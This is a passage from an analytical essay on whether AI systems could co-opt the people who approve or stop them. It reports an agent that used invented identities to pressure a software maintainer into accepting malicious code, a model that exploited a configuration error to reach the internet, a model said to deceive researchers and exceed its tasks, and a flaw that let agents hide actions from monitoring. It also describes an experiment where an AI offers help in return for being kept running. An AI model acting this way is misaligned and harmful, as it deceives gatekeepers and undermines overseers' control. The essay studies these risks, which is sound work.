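The participants also had very little at stake, which makes them poor stand-ins for powerful people. Marin, the invented judge, dissented when she valued opposing a law at 2 and stood to lose 1 by doing so. A bribe raises the amount she would lose, while persuasion changes her beliefs about the law. If a conversation lowered her estimate of the law's harm by 13 percent, she would still value opposing it at 1.74, and she would still dissent. A reduction of that size would change the vote only of a judge who was already close to giving way.

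A minister also has staff who can check claims and opponents who will argue the other side. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. So being well informed may help a little, though the better-informed participants were still ordinary members of the public talking to a stranger.

### The maintainer who refused

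In July 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps on its own, put pressure on a real gatekeeper during a cybersecurity challenge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and also funded the persuasion experiments, ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

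AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The code needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

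Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It turned to a person because it needed that person's approval to reach a solution. This gives some support to the idea that an AI would try to work through people who control something it needs. But the agent was pursuing the task its testers had set, so the incident doesn't show an AI with a hidden goal. In some runs a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable by permitted means. AISI can't say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

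The refusal shows that an alert person can stop such an attempt, but it is almost no evidence of how often people would. Even if nine maintainers in ten gave in to this kind of pressure, a single case would still end in refusal one time in ten. We would need to see about 59 refusals in a row to be reasonably confident that fewer than one in twenty would give in. Even at a rate of one in twenty, an agent that approached 20 maintainers would have a 64 percent chance of at least one approval. AISI says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

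In AISI's account, the agent used deception and pressure but offered the maintainer no reward, so the refusal is also weak evidence of how he or she would have responded to one. The false identities may matter more for influencing elites, because an agent that can invent colleagues or members of the public might convince a gatekeeper that everyone else has already agreed, much as Jimmy Hoffa apparently tried to do with his jurors.

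### People who work for AI agents

An AI's owner can give it a budget for paying people. RentAHuman, a website that two software developers launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up, by the company's own count. But signing up takes little effort, and there may not be much work. A reporter who tried the site for two days earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

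*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job offers on the site. Only 99 of them, about a third, came through the channels that software uses to post automatically, and a person could have written some of that software. The offers included several kinds of abuse, including credential fraud and impersonation.

The site shows that many people don't object in principle to being paid by an AI agent. But JURIST notes that the agent usually works for a company or a developer, so the worker is taking a human employer's money. Someone who photographs a building for $20 also has no power to block anything, so paying him isn't co-optation. A person who lends an agent a verified identity comes closer, because she is selling access that the agent couldn't get by itself. Mehta and Deshkumar's categories describe what the offers asked for, so they don't show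 whether anyone accepted.

Experiments on dishonesty are also relevant, because an official who takes a bribe has to live with having done it. In 2025 the behavioural scientist Nils Köbis and colleagues published experiments in which people delegated tasks to machines. According to a summary in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), people asked for more dishonesty when they could set a general goal or supply training examples than when they had to spell out each action. Machines also carried out fully unethical instructions much more often than human delegates did.

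This could make some gatekeepers cheaper to win over. In the version of Dal Bó's model where voters have a conscience, a judge who loses 4 by voting yes has to be paid 5 for her vote. If leaving the decision to an AI assistant, with a vague instruction to clear the backlog, cut her loss to 1, she would only have to be paid 2. An executive might likewise tell an AI to get a product approved by Friday and avoid asking how it dealt with the safety report. But in these experiments people used machines for their own ends, and no machine offered them anything in return for protecting it.

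*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which participants reported the results of die rolls and could profit by lying. The advice they received was written by GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards. Advice encouraging dishonesty made them more dishonest even when they knew that an AI had written it, while advice encouraging honesty had no effect. The paper suggests that people can use an AI adviser as a scapegoat. The sums and the lies were small, so the experiment only hints at how an official might excuse herself and doesn't show what she would do.

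### An experiment that would test the offer itself

None of these studies tested whether an official or executive would accept a reward from an AI, and possibly nobody has. A useful experiment would recruit managers and civil servants who approve technology in their real jobs. Each would read a safety report that recommends suspending an AI system, then decide whether to keep it running. To give the decision a cost, the researchers would take £200 from a donation to a charity whenever someone kept the system running against the report's advice. They would assign the participants at random to four groups:

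- **No offer:** the participant decides without any help or reward.
- **Free help:** the AI helps with something the participant values, such as a job application, whatever she decides.
- **Conditional help:** the AI offers the same help only if she keeps it running.
- **Human offer:** a human consultant who wants the system kept running makes the same conditional offer.

If conditional help produced more approvals than free help, the condition itself would have influenced people. This would distinguish co-optation from gratitude or a good impression of the product. Comparing responses to the AI's offer and the consultant's would show whether people are more or less careful with an AI. The researchers should also count how many participants reported the offer, since one report could expose the whole scheme. A further version could have committees of five decide together, to test whether one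 acceptance leads to others.

The experiment would be hard to run well. If 20 percent of participants approved the system without an offer and 30 percent did with one, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. The full experiment would need nearly 1,200 experienced officials, and they would know that they were in a study and that their careers were safe. Students would be easier to recruit, but they have never been held responsible for a decision like this.

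In a separate test, researchers could give AI agents a budget and a task that a simulated official refuses to approve, then count how often the agents offer her something without being told to.

### The companies that decide on deployment

The people who can most directly stop an AI today run the companies that build it. In several decisions in 2026, they appeared to give way as the co-optation hypothesis predicts, but the money they make from AI and their fear of rivals are a simpler explanation.

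On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its main justification was a collective action problem, because the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). A personal post from inside the company, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the old policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones.

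OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

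The gap in OpenAI's product line lasted less than two months, ending when the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Then Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its competitors. On 30 November it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models. Anthropic said no safety incident had prompted the six-week delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*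 (2026) reports that the company had already promised a policy on the pace of development by that date.

The delay shows that a company can slow down alone despite competition, at least for six weeks. A long pause would hurt a company far more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) are the danger that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely.

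In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical reply, thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant developer took part. His answer would help explain the February decision. If he would want the pause, Anthropic faces an assurance problem; otherwise, rivals are only part of the reason for that decision.

OpenAI's leaders describe a similar difficulty. At a staff meeting in September, chief executive Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary joint pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). On 30 November, he and president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They said OpenAI had lost ground to competitors by pausing, and had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. InfoCom's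 *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that their text leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

Enforcement matters because the companies may be in the same position as the law firms that could gain by taking each other's clients. Suppose a joint pause is worth 2 to each company, counting lost revenue and added safety, but a company that kept going while the others paused would gain 5. Each would be tempted to break the agreement, even though all prefer a joint pause to none.

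All of this could happen without an AI rewarding anyone. A company driven by commercial incentives would likely want a strong product and readily replace one model with another, whereas an executive co-opted by a particular model would likely try to protect it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 after it misbehaved and sold its successor instead, as the commercial explanation predicts.

Commercial pressure could make executives easier to co-opt, even though it isn't itself co-optation. Suppose competition has raised the value an executive places on releasing a model to 95, and she values holding it back at 100. An extra benefit of 6 is then enough to change her decision. If competition had raised the value of release only to 40, the benefit would have to exceed 60.

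To check for this, an investigator could compare the help an executive got from her company's AI before and after she made decisions about it. It would be suspicious if the help improved after favourable decisions but didn't improve for colleagues who had no say in them. The lack of public reports of this isn't very reassuring, because companies don't always see what their agents do. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research said they had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

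Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Such evaluators would be well placed to make the comparison, but thezvi writes that both companies have withheld the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.
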